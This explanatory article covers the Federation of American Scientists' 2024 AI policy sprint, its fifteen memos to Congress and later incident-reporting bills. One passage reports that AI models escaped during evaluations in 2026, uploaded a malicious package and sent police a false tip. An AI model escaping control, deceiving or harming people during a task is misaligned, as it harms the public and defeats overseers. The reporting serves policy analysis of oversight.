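# The Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint of 2024 and its proposals to Congress

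## How the sprint worked and which fifteen proposals it produced

The AI Legislation Policy Sprint was a short programme in which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US science policy think tank, helped outside experts turn ideas about artificial intelligence into proposals that Congress could enact. It opened with a public call in early 2024 and ended in the last week of June, when FAS published fifteen memos through its Day One Project. The project collects and publishes short policy proposals that are ready to act on. FAS says it was founded in 1945, when scientists organised in response to the atomic bomb, and describes itself as nonpartisan (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

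After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, congressional committees held hearings on AI, senators convened a series of "AI Insight Forums" with outside experts, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the most advanced models to report to the government. In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House launched an AI task force of 24 members, split evenly between the parties and co-chaired by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *Bipartisan AI Task Force Report*. Yet *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation*, the call for ideas from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), noted that Congress had passed none of the many AI frameworks before it, and attributed this partly to narrow and opposite majorities in the two chambers. No statute covered AI in general, and what Congress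 had enacted was piecemeal. For example, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2024, the annual defence policy law, directed the Pentagon to pay outsiders for finding security flaws in AI models it was adopting.

A member of Congress introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to a committee, where most bills stop. If the committee takes it up, members amend the text at a meeting called a markup and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. If that chamber passes the bill, the other must pass the same text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires and must be reintroduced under a new number. To avoid this, sponsors often try to attach their text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. The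 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so the proposals in the June 2024 memos had about six months to become law in that Congress, with a general election during that time.

Several of the sprint's proposals need two laws: an authorisation, which creates a programme and permits spending on it, and an appropriation, which supplies the funds. If Congress authorised a teacher fellowship but appropriated nothing for it, the fellowship would exist in law, but the agency could do only what its existing budget allowed.

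### From the call to the memos

FAS asked for proposals that were "bipartisan and pragmatic" and that addressed both the risks and the potential benefits of AI. The four focus areas were AI in education, governance and regulatory models, innovation, and trust and safety. Trust and safety covered topics ranging from student privacy and disinformation to dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security and may also help to defend it. FAS wanted applicants with expert knowledge but did not require policy experience. Its list of suitable applicants included graduate students, lawyers, teachers, labour organisers and journalists.

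Applications closed on 29 March 2024. FAS planned to reply by 10 April and start in mid-April. Participants would attend three or four sessions, meet veteran policymakers, and draft on their own time with a mentor from the FAS staff and help from its editors. FAS expected this to take three to four hours a week. Each accepted proposal earned a stipend of $1,500. Proposals would usually run 1,000 to 3,000 words, and FAS asked for legislative proposals rather than the recommendations to federal agencies that had filled its earlier memos. It hoped participants would later pitch their ideas by video to policymakers and congressional staff. FAS promised to work with its "legislative partners" on the proposals but warned that it could not guarantee anyone would take them up.

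Participants had about ten weeks, from mid-April to the end of June, or some 30 to 40 hours of work each at the advertised pace. That is enough for a clear request and a rough budget but probably too little for a costed programme, which helps to explain some of the loose arithmetic below. In Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support Its Role*, an FAS writer calls Alex Srdanovic, who wrote one of the fifteen memos, a colleague, so not all the authors were outsiders.

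The sprint's landing page, the Federation of American Scientists' *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024), is dated 4 March 2024, but it lists the final proposals and mentions a Senate roadmap on AI that was not published until May. FAS evidently reused an older page. The memos with a visible date came out between 24 and 28 June. Dutta (2024), a participant, announced publication on his own site on 28 June in *Policy memo published for the FAS AI Legislation Policy Sprint*. Using the landing page's March date would wrongly place the memos before bills that preceded them.

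FAS sorted the fifteen memos into four on research and innovation, three on trust, safety and privacy, six on education, and two on health. These headings differ from the four focus areas in the call, and governance and regulatory models no longer has its own heading. The four memos closest to AI safety cover incident reporting, early warning of dangerous capabilities, a foundation for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and legal protection for researchers.

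### Schools and teachers

The largest single sum in the proposals is $500 million, for state plans on AI in schools. The Education Department would make grants to state education agencies, which would spend twelve months planning and then support school districts for at least two years. Each state would need at least three district teams, a university that trains teachers, and non-profits with expertise in AI and in accessible technology. All of them would use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. Six per cent of the money, or $30 million if Congress granted the full sum, would pay for a federal centre to advise the states.

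The next largest proposal was for teacher training. *A National Training Program for AI-Ready Students* (Drozda, 2024) proposed a "Digital Frontier Teaching Corps" under the National Science Foundation. Selected teachers would be paid to study AI, data science and computing over three summers. At full scale the programme would cost $250 million a year: $150 million for 5,000 scholarships, $50 million for one training site per state, and $50 million for grants to teacher colleges. Drozda promised that by the third year 50,000 educators would be "on the path" to preparing students for the future of work.

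The memo's rollout table does not support the figure of 50,000 teachers. It shows 500 teachers in training in the first year, 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third, for a total of 3,500. The total reaches 12,000 by the end of the fifth year. Even three years at the full capacity of 5,000 a year would produce only 15,000, and the programme would not pass 50,000 until about its thirteenth year. These totals may also be too high, because a teacher on a three-year fellowship may be counted in each year. Scholarships cost $30,000 each, so 50,000 of them would cost $1.5 billion. Drozda may have meant to include colleagues whom the fellows would go on to teach, but the memo does not say how many each fellow would reach. The table also falls short of the promised 500 site leaders, with 35 in the fourth year and 50 in the fifth.

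The evidence for the training method is stronger. Drozda modelled it on the National Writing Project, a long-running network in which teachers train one another, and cites randomised trials that found gains in students' writing. Those trials do not show whether the same format works for AI. The estimated return of $171 billion a year has even weaker support. It assumes that the programme would increase the growth the country captures from AI by five per cent, and Drozda offers no evidence for that figure.

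Bickerstaff, DePriest and Crouch (2024), in *Establish a Teacher AI Literacy Development Program*, also asked NSF for national AI literacy standards for teachers, a shared library of training materials and grants to teacher colleges. They reported that fewer than 20% of teachers felt adequately equipped to use tools such as ChatGPT. They did not say what the program would cost and acknowledged that they had no long-term cost projection. Ernest (2024), in *A National Center for AI in Education*, proposed a university-based research centre that would begin with teachers in five states and run field trials of at least two AI tools.

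*GenAI in Education Research Accelerator (GenAiRA)*, by Betts, Gunderia and colleagues (2024), also addresses a problem with evidence. A conventional trial of a classroom product can take years, by which time the vendor may have replaced the product. The paper proposes that the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the Education Department's research arm, accept shorter studies, with published minimum standards for sample size and duration. It points to the faster review routes that the Food and Drug Administration uses for some drugs. The comparison is imperfect because a drug on a fast route still needs approval before sale, whereas schools are already buying AI tools that nobody has tested.

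The sixth education memo covers software that schools already use to monitor students' online activity. In *Addressing the Disproportionate Impacts of Student Online Activity Monitoring Software*, Fuller and Kubatzky (2024) reported that nearly nine in ten teachers say their school monitors students this way, and that special education teachers are more likely than others to know students whom the police contacted as a result. They called for federal data on the practice, yearly notices to parents, technical help for districts, and doubling the budget of the department's Office for Civil Rights from $140 million to $280 million. Complaints to that office had nearly tripled since 2009, while its staff had shrunk by about a tenth. The $280 million figure matched the request in an existing bill, the Showing Up For Students Act.

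### Health, founders, workspaces and children's voices

Of the two health memos, *Establish Data-Sharing Standards for the Development of AI Models in Healthcare* makes the more modest request. NIST would lead other agencies in writing rules for how hospitals may remove identifying details from patient records and share the records with AI developers, at a cost of $5 million over about 24 months. Technical formats for exchanging such data already exist, so the new work would concern who may use the data and for what. The other memo proposes federal audits, at least once a year, of the bias and reliability of AI tools that help clinicians make decisions. Hospitals would have to take part to keep treating patients covered by Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. The memo gives no cost estimate.

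In *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa*, Burke (2024) cites the finding that immigrants founded or co-founded 65% of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, and proposes a ten-year pilot visa for founders from selected countries, including India, Israel, Ukraine and the members of the European Union. An applicant would need to own at least 20% of an AI start-up that had raised $500,000 from American investors, and to live in an Opportunity Zone, an economically distressed area with tax advantages for investment. The government would have to decide within 30 days, and fees would cover the cost. To renew after two years, a founder would need a company that had hired five Americans in its first year and had either raised another $1.5 million or increased its revenue by an average of 10% a month. That rate compounds to nearly tenfold growth over 24 months, so most founders would probably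 renew by raising money.

Small firms that want secret defence work need an accredited secure room, which takes years to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The memo includes a complete draft section of a bill, under which the Defense Department would start a pilot within 180 days, contract with private operators of shared secure space, speed up accreditation and report to Congress; the pilot would end after five years. FAS put the cost at $0, reasoning that a market already existed. One company in that market, Nooks, had about 150 individual spaces for classified work in Virginia, Colorado and California, according to Australian Financial Review's *Welcome to WeWork for spies* (2024).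 But the draft also calls for a senior official, new regulations and yearly reports, which the department would have to staff.

The last and most precise of the eleven proposals would amend COPPA 2.0, a bill to update the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. That law requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The bill makes an exception for voice recordings if the company uses them only in place of typed words, "to perform a task", or to engage with its service, and then deletes them. Dutta saw two gaps in this exception. A company might count training its own AI model as a "task", so Dutta's first edit ties the task to the child's use of the service. A company might also delete the recording but keep the audio features, which are numerical measurements extracted from the voice and are enough to train a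 voice model, so the second edit extends the duty of deletion to "any extracted audio-based features". Dutta also wanted rules for making recordings anonymous, and wanted the law to treat an AI avatar generated from a child's image or voice as personal information.

The full slate, with the costs that the memos give:

| Proposal | Request to Congress | Lead agency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research and innovation** | | | |
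| NIST foundation, by Srdanovic | Authorise an independent foundation to support NIST's work on AI | NIST | Would raise private money |
| Shared classified workspaces | Five-year pilot | Defense Department | $0 |
| Founder visa, by Burke | Ten-year pilot visa for AI founders | Citizenship and Immigration Services | Covered by fees |
| Safe harbor for researchers | Bounties for safety flaws; legal protection for good-faith research | Defense Department (bounties) | None given |
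| **Trust, safety and privacy** | | | |
| AI incident reporting | Voluntary national reporting hub | NIST | $10–25 million a year |
| Early warning system | Clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities | Bureau of Industry and Security | $8 million a year at first |
| Children's voice privacy, by Dutta | Edits to COPPA 2.0 | Federal Trade Commission | None given |
| **Education** | | | |
| Teacher AI literacy, by Bickerstaff and colleagues | Standards, materials and grants | NSF | None given |
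| Student monitoring software, by Fuller and Kubatzky | Data, notices to parents, civil rights enforcement | Education Department | $280 million a year for the civil rights office |
| National centre, by Ernest | University-based research centre | Education Department | None given |
| State plans for AI in schools | Grants and a technical assistance centre | Education Department | $500 million |
| Teacher training corps, by Drozda | Paid summer fellowships and training sites | NSF | $250 million a year at full scale |
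| Research accelerator, by Betts and colleagues | Faster studies of classroom AI | IES | None given |
| **Health** | | | |
| Health data sharing | Standards for anonymising and using records | NIST | $5 million over about 24 months |
| Health equity | Yearly audits of clinical AI | Medicare and Medicaid agency | None given |

The two reporting systems would together cost at most $33 million a year, about an eighth of what the teaching corps would cost at full scale, and cost did not distinguish the safety proposals from the others.

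### What Congress did

In education, the clearest movement came from the executive branch. IES funded four research centres on generative AI in education. One is a $10 million centre at the University of Georgia that began on 1 September 2024, according to IES's *National Center on Generative AI for Uplifting STEM+C Education (GENIUS Center)* (2024). It resembles what Ernest had asked for, but it started only ten weeks after Ernest's memo, so the memo probably did not prompt it. It also needed no new statute. An executive order of April 2025 also gave priority to AI training for teachers, according to Whinnery, Fischer and Kuwayama's *State Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidelines* (2026). NSF then presented an $11 million project to train 2,500 to 3,000 teachers as a way to carry out the order. The project spends about $4,000 per teacher, compared with $30,000 for a place in Drozda's corps,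 and pays for far less of each teacher's time.

Bills on the same subjects appeared in Congress. The LIFT AI Act, H.R. 9211 in the 118th Congress, was reintroduced in the next Congress as H.R. 5584. According to the text at Congress.wiki, it would fund universities and non-profits to develop AI literacy curricula, teacher training and ways of measuring the results. This overlaps with the programme that Bickerstaff and colleagues proposed, although theirs also included national standards for teachers. The overlap is weak evidence of influence because so many groups were asking for AI literacy at the same time. FAS was still asking for it in January 2026, when *The FAIR in Education Act* (Fullilove, Mammino and Sheckells, 2026) proposed a new federal plan for AI in schools.

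The workspace and COPPA memos can be tested more strictly because both contain exact statutory wording. The workspace draft defines the phrase "shared commercial classified infrastructure". If a later NDAA repeated the phrase with its definition, the memo or its drafter would be the likely source. A general provision on access to secure rooms would be much weaker evidence, since Congress had already backed the idea in the NDAA for fiscal year 2018 and in an intelligence law for fiscal year 2022. In COPPA 2.0, the equivalent evidence would be the memo's wording on extracted audio features. Without such a match, neither memo can be credited with later text on its subject.

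FAS also endorsed bills that others had written, three of which cleared the House science committee at a markup on 11 September 2024. The Expanding AI Voices Act would have written into law an NSF programme that builds AI research capacity at historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions. The Small Business AI Act, H.R. 9197, would have had NIST prepare guidance for small firms. The NSF AI Education Act would have offered scholarships in AI and fellowships for teachers. The FAS press release uses the number H.R. 9403 for both the Expanding AI Voices Act and the education bill, which it also calls the "Expand AI Act" in one place. The education bill was H.R. 9402, according to The Learning Agency's *AI and Education in the Next Trump Administration*. Because the release mixes up the two bills' names, the sponsors it lists for them are also doubtful.

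None of the three became law before the 118th Congress ended. They also did not grow out of the sprint. The Senate version of the education bill, the U.S. Senate's *NSF AI Education Act of 2024* (2024), dates from 22 May, a month before the memos appeared, and no memo dealt with AI guidance for small businesses. If anything, the bills may have influenced the memos. Drozda describes the teaching corps as going beyond the NSF AI Education Act, so that bill was evidently already familiar.

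One of two House packages from 2026 contains traces of the endorsed bills. The American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, dates from April 2026 and combines many separate AI measures. Its table of contents at Bill Sponsor lists sections on expanding capacity in AI science, AI scholarships and fellowships, and research into AI in education, all close to the subjects of the 2024 bills. A section on a National STEM Teacher Corps sounds like Drozda's proposal, but Congress had already authorised a pilot under that name in 2022. H.R. 8516 will expire if it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The other package, the Great American AI Act, came out in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before it is introduced as a bill.

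## Reporting AI incidents and dangerous capabilities to the government

In July 2023, a year before the sprint, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create a database of AI-related breaches, failures and misuse. It made the proposal in *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, while the White House was collecting comments for the strategy. Companies and users would report incidents voluntarily, and the department would share anonymised data with developers, researchers and policymakers. According to Virtualization Review's *Scientists Seek Government Database to Track Harm from Rising 'AI Incidents'* (2023), FAS's underlying letter cited the National Transportation Safety Board's database of aviation accidents as a model and asked for NIST to help design the new one. FAS believed that the Homeland Security Act of 2002 already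 gave the department the authority to create the database without new legislation.

Two of the sprint's memos proposed reporting systems to Congress. The first, an incident hub at NIST, would gather reports of harm that AI systems had caused or could plausibly cause. The second, an early warning system at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, would alert the government to a model's dangerous capabilities before anyone misused them.

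### An incident hub at NIST

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, which would take reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public. Croxton, Robusto and their colleagues worked at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Members of ARI's government affairs team took part in the sprint (Robusto, 2024, *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*).

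Croxton and colleagues defined the hub's scope using two definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a later version of the proposal, gives the example of a company that agreed to pay more than $2 million after being accused of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants with a tenant-screening algorithm.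 That case counts as an incident, while a laboratory's discovery that its model could help someone make a chemical weapon would be a hazard. The hub would therefore also receive some of the reports meant for the early warning system.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to this kind of breadth. In the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he warned that sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce little useful information, and preferred a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The burden matters less in a voluntary system, but the hub's staff would still have to sort complaints about biased software from reports of weapons risks. Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, suggested a narrower definition, under which an incident is any situation that invalidates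 a system's safety case, the developer's structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. This definition fits advanced models well but would leave out the tenant-screening product unless its vendor had written such an argument. As of July 2025, no definition was generally accepted, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Contributors would say whether an event was an accident or deliberate misuse and describe the harm. The form would allow much detail but require little, because each required field gives a company another reason not to file. Contributors could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff, and only government agencies would see sensitive specifications of AI systems. In return, contributors might get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data. A company could refuse to share even a redacted version of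 its report with other contributors, but would then lose that access.

Employees would also need protection from retaliation. Croxton and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. They suggested copying the whistleblower provisions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed three months later.

Croxton and colleagues chose NIST because it works closely with companies and does not regulate them. Their model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential channel for pilots and other aviation staff that NASA runs as a neutral party on behalf of the aviation regulator. NIST also had experience in cybersecurity, where its experts analyse entries from a public list of known software flaws and publish the results in the National Vulnerability Database. The other candidate was the Cybersecurity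 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but they doubted that it had the expertise to handle discrimination or biological threats.

A voluntary system may miss the most important incidents, because companies have the least reason to file the reports that would hurt them most. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a framework that requires companies and other responsible parties to report certain incidents promptly to an independent body. Croxton and colleagues replied that voluntary reporting builds public trust and earns goodwill from enforcement agencies, that confidentiality makes it more attractive, and that whistleblowers come forward when companies do not. They also noted that existing databases, which rely mostly on news reports, probably capture a small fraction of incidents.

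The aviation model supports CSET's approach more than it supports a purely voluntary hub. Aircraft operators in the United States must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, while NASA's confidential system collects reports of less serious events. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Croxton and colleagues proposed confidentiality for companies but no comparable immunity, only "steps" to minimise retribution if the hub passed a report to an enforcement agency.

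The estimated cost of $10–25 million a year has a weak basis. According to a footnote, the lower figure comes from the initial funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models and does not process reports from the public. The upper figure is derived from the $73.9 million that a cyber incident programme received in fiscal year 2024. That programme is mandatory and involves writing regulations, so a voluntary hub should cost less, but the footnote gives no reason for reducing the amount to about a third. Neither figure is based on an expected number of reports.

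### An early warning system at BIS

Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, want defenders to have time to prepare if a model unexpectedly acquires a dangerous ability, before the news leaks or someone publishes it. Their paper for the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, divides the work of handling such discoveries among finders, coordinators and defenders. Finders, who include company staff, government evaluators and independent researchers, discover the ability. Coordinators receive the reports, judge their urgency and send them on. Defenders, such as government agencies and AI companies, reduce the danger or use the ability for protection.

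The memo illustrates this with a case in four steps:

1. A company developing a model finds that it can detect and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems without human help.
2. The company worries about attacks on critical infrastructure and reports the finding to the government coordinator.
3. The coordinator assesses the report and passes it to CISA, the lead agency for such threats.
4. CISA confirms that the model can find certain weaknesses in older systems, then contracts with the developer and infrastructure operators to find and patch them.

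Under the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would coordinate the reporting. BIS was already receiving reports from developers under Executive Order 14110, and it knew the industry through its export controls on advanced chips. But it had not been assigned to distribute the reports and lacked the staff to do so. Congress would fund an office at BIS and require developers of the most advanced models to report to it, while smaller developers and independent researchers could report voluntarily. The office would set out when reports were exempt from freedom of information requests, adapt whistleblower protections, and ask Congress for further legal protections where existing law fell short.

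Separate working groups of agencies, companies and civil society organisations would handle chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, deception and political manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous models. If a company found that its model could help a novice obtain a pathogen, the biological weapons group would check the finding and plan a response. This division of work copies the arrangement for critical infrastructure, in which a federal agency is responsible for each sector. Threats to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a longer report on the same scheme, also recommended that developers prepare response plans and build relationships with defenders in advance.

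A report would identify the developer and the model and fully describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, including their results and the people involved. It would also describe current and planned safeguards and state how much computing power the developer had used in training, for how long, on which chips and where. Kraprayoon and colleagues excluded the model's architecture, its training data and the techniques used to train and fine-tune it, because a rival or foreign government could steal these details to build a competing system.

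They estimated that the BIS office would cost $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, which is $80,000 per report if there are 100 and $8,000 if there are 1,000. They expected five to ten companies to file most of the early reports. If those companies filed all of them, each would send between 10 and 200 a year, or almost four a week at the upper end. The estimate is more useful than the hub's because it is based on a workload, but it covers only sorting reports and checking compliance. The working groups and any contract like the one in the CISA example would cost extra.

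### How the designs fared after 2024

Kraprayoon and colleagues warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed their main reason for choosing BIS, which was that companies already reported there. It also strengthened their case for a statute, because a president cannot revoke an act of Congress. Trump partly reversed course in June 2026, when he signed an order that signalled more oversight of the most powerful models on national security grounds, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

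The proposed compute threshold is outdated. Kraprayoon and colleagues would have required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only a few companies could afford. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would therefore have exempted most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released that year.

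The memo anticipated this problem and proposed letting officials lower the threshold, for example to 10^25, if better algorithms or new ways of using released models made less computing power dangerous. Officials could also raise it to 10^27 if models at the original level proved harmless or society adapted to them. But they would need to know when to lower it, and Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high. If developers below the threshold do not have to report, the government may not learn that it is too high. Excluding training techniques from the reports would make this harder to discover, since those techniques help explain how a developer got more capability from less computing power.

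In June 2024, Kraprayoon and colleagues judged that existing models' capabilities raised no immediate concern. They proposed a small office that would act as a "fire alarm" and could grow later. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. An outside review by the research group Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear.

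This is close to the memo's example. A company found the ability in its own model, and defenders used the model to look for weaknesses before attackers could. The middle two steps differed. Congress had created no coordinating office, so Anthropic decided which defenders would get the model first. It had commercial relationships with potential recipients and no public duty to put, for example, a small water utility ahead of a large software firm. Early warning gives defenders time, but they also need people to write patches, so a government coordinator would not have solved the whole problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (November 2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers.

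The incident hub faced a different test in the summer of 2026, when several companies' models broke into real computer systems while being evaluated. In July, OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases. Its researchers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, according to the company's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026). One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models.

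These disclosures support Croxton and colleagues' claim that companies will sometimes report against their immediate interest. But companies can disclose only what they have noticed, and they choose when to do it. In July another Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026). Outsiders also cannot tell how many cases went undisclosed. A voluntary hub would have given the companies a common form and the government a single record, but would not have set a deadline for reporting.

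### Reporting bills in Congress and California's law

Congress was already considering incident reporting when the memos appeared. In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, had introduced the Secure AI Act, which would have created a public database of AI safety and security incidents. Croxton and colleagues discussed that bill in their memo, so any influence ran from the bill to the memo. Earlier, in April, *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* (Castro 2024) had called for a national incident database at the AI Safety Institute.

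In the House, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9720, followed on 20 September 2024 and passed the science committee five days later, according to Congress Docket's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024). It would have directed NIST to add AI weaknesses to its vulnerability database and to study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed, which is much less than creating a hub. Robusto wrote that ARI supported this bill and the Secure AI Act, but did not claim that ARI had shaped either. The three bills the Federation of American Scientists endorsed that month dealt with other subjects. Neither reporting bill became law before the 118th Congress ended.

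California acted first with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The 2026 break-ins injured nobody, so they probably fell outside the law.

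Three federal proposals followed in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June, would have required developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS, and fined them $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, thought a separate reporting bill would have a better chance and introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, H.R. 9477, the same month. In July, the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposed a revised framework in the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925. It shortened the draft's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

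| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hub (Croxton and colleagues) | Anyone, voluntarily | Incident or hazard as the OECD defines them | None | NIST |
| Early warning system (Kraprayoon and colleagues) | Developers above 10^26 operations; others voluntarily | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | None given | BIS |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency services office |
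| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Incident, near miss or dangerous capability | 7 days | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 operations; the public voluntarily | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Commerce under secretary for AI security |

Moran's bill comes closest to combining the two memos. Developers would report attempts by a model to evade human control, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They would also report near misses in which only luck had prevented an incident. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities, so a capable model would not be exempt just because it was trained with little computing power. No government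 could use a report to regulate or penalise the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty, an assurance the hub memo lacks. If the bill had been in force and the department had designated Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had seven days to report the model's hacking ability. It is less clear whether the company would have had to report the break-ins, because the bill exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to provoke.

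The FRONTIER Act is broader than SB 53 in that it covers loss of control even when no one is injured. Its weakness is the threshold, which was evidently meant to be 10^26 operations but is printed in the introduced text as "10✖26", or 260. Officials could raise the figure but not lower it, although they would also have to take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been exempt, and the under secretary could not have lowered the threshold to cover them.

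The wording of the FRONTIER Act suggests that it draws on California's SB 53. Its definition of a critical safety incident has the same four parts in the same order, and both texts include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Neither FAS memo uses this definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the hub authors' own organisation, was still asking for changes to the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The sponsors of H.R. 8516, which has a subtitle on AI incidents, instead presented it as a response to the House AI task force's report, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026).

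House committees approved eleven AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

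## Paying for government testing and protecting outside researchers

A system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities depends on people testing models to find them. In 2024 AI companies did much of this testing themselves. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the companies did not release evaluations that others could reproduce. Two of the sprint's memos proposed ways to strengthen testing outside the companies. Alex Srdanovic of FAS wanted a foundation to raise private money for NIST, which houses the government's AI testers. Klyman and colleagues wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models without the companies' permission.

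### A foundation for NIST

In FAS's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, Srdanovic attributed NIST's difficulties to funding, pay and purchasing rules. The agency's budget was around $1–1.3 billion a year, small compared with the industries it sets standards for, and Congress had given it less than it requested since fiscal year 2022. A 2023 Government Accountability Office report found that NIST struggled to compete with private employers for specialists. Srdanovic cited a much older inspector general's report, from 2005, as evidence that purchasing rules held back innovation. NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. A 2023 study cited in Tech Policy Press found that 63% of research facilities on its two campuses failed to meet the Commerce Department's standard.

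An agency-related foundation is an independent charity that Congress authorises to raise private money for an agency's mission. Donations are tax-deductible. The foundation can spend the money itself, for example by paying fellows or running a competition, or give it to the agency if the law allows the agency to accept it. Srdanovic's model was the CDC Foundation, which Congress authorised in 1992 to support the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One law lets the health secretary accept unconditional gifts, and another lets the CDC's director accept money and voluntary services from the foundation.

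Srdanovic reported that the CDC Foundation had raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for 1,400 programmes. Three months later, an FAS colleague wrote in Tech Policy Press that the total was $1.6 billion. Even the higher figure averages about $75 million a year, and it includes emergency fundraising during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Agriculture Department's foundation had raised a total of $124 million. Measurement and standards have less public appeal than disease control, so the agricultural figure may be a better guide to what a NIST foundation could raise.

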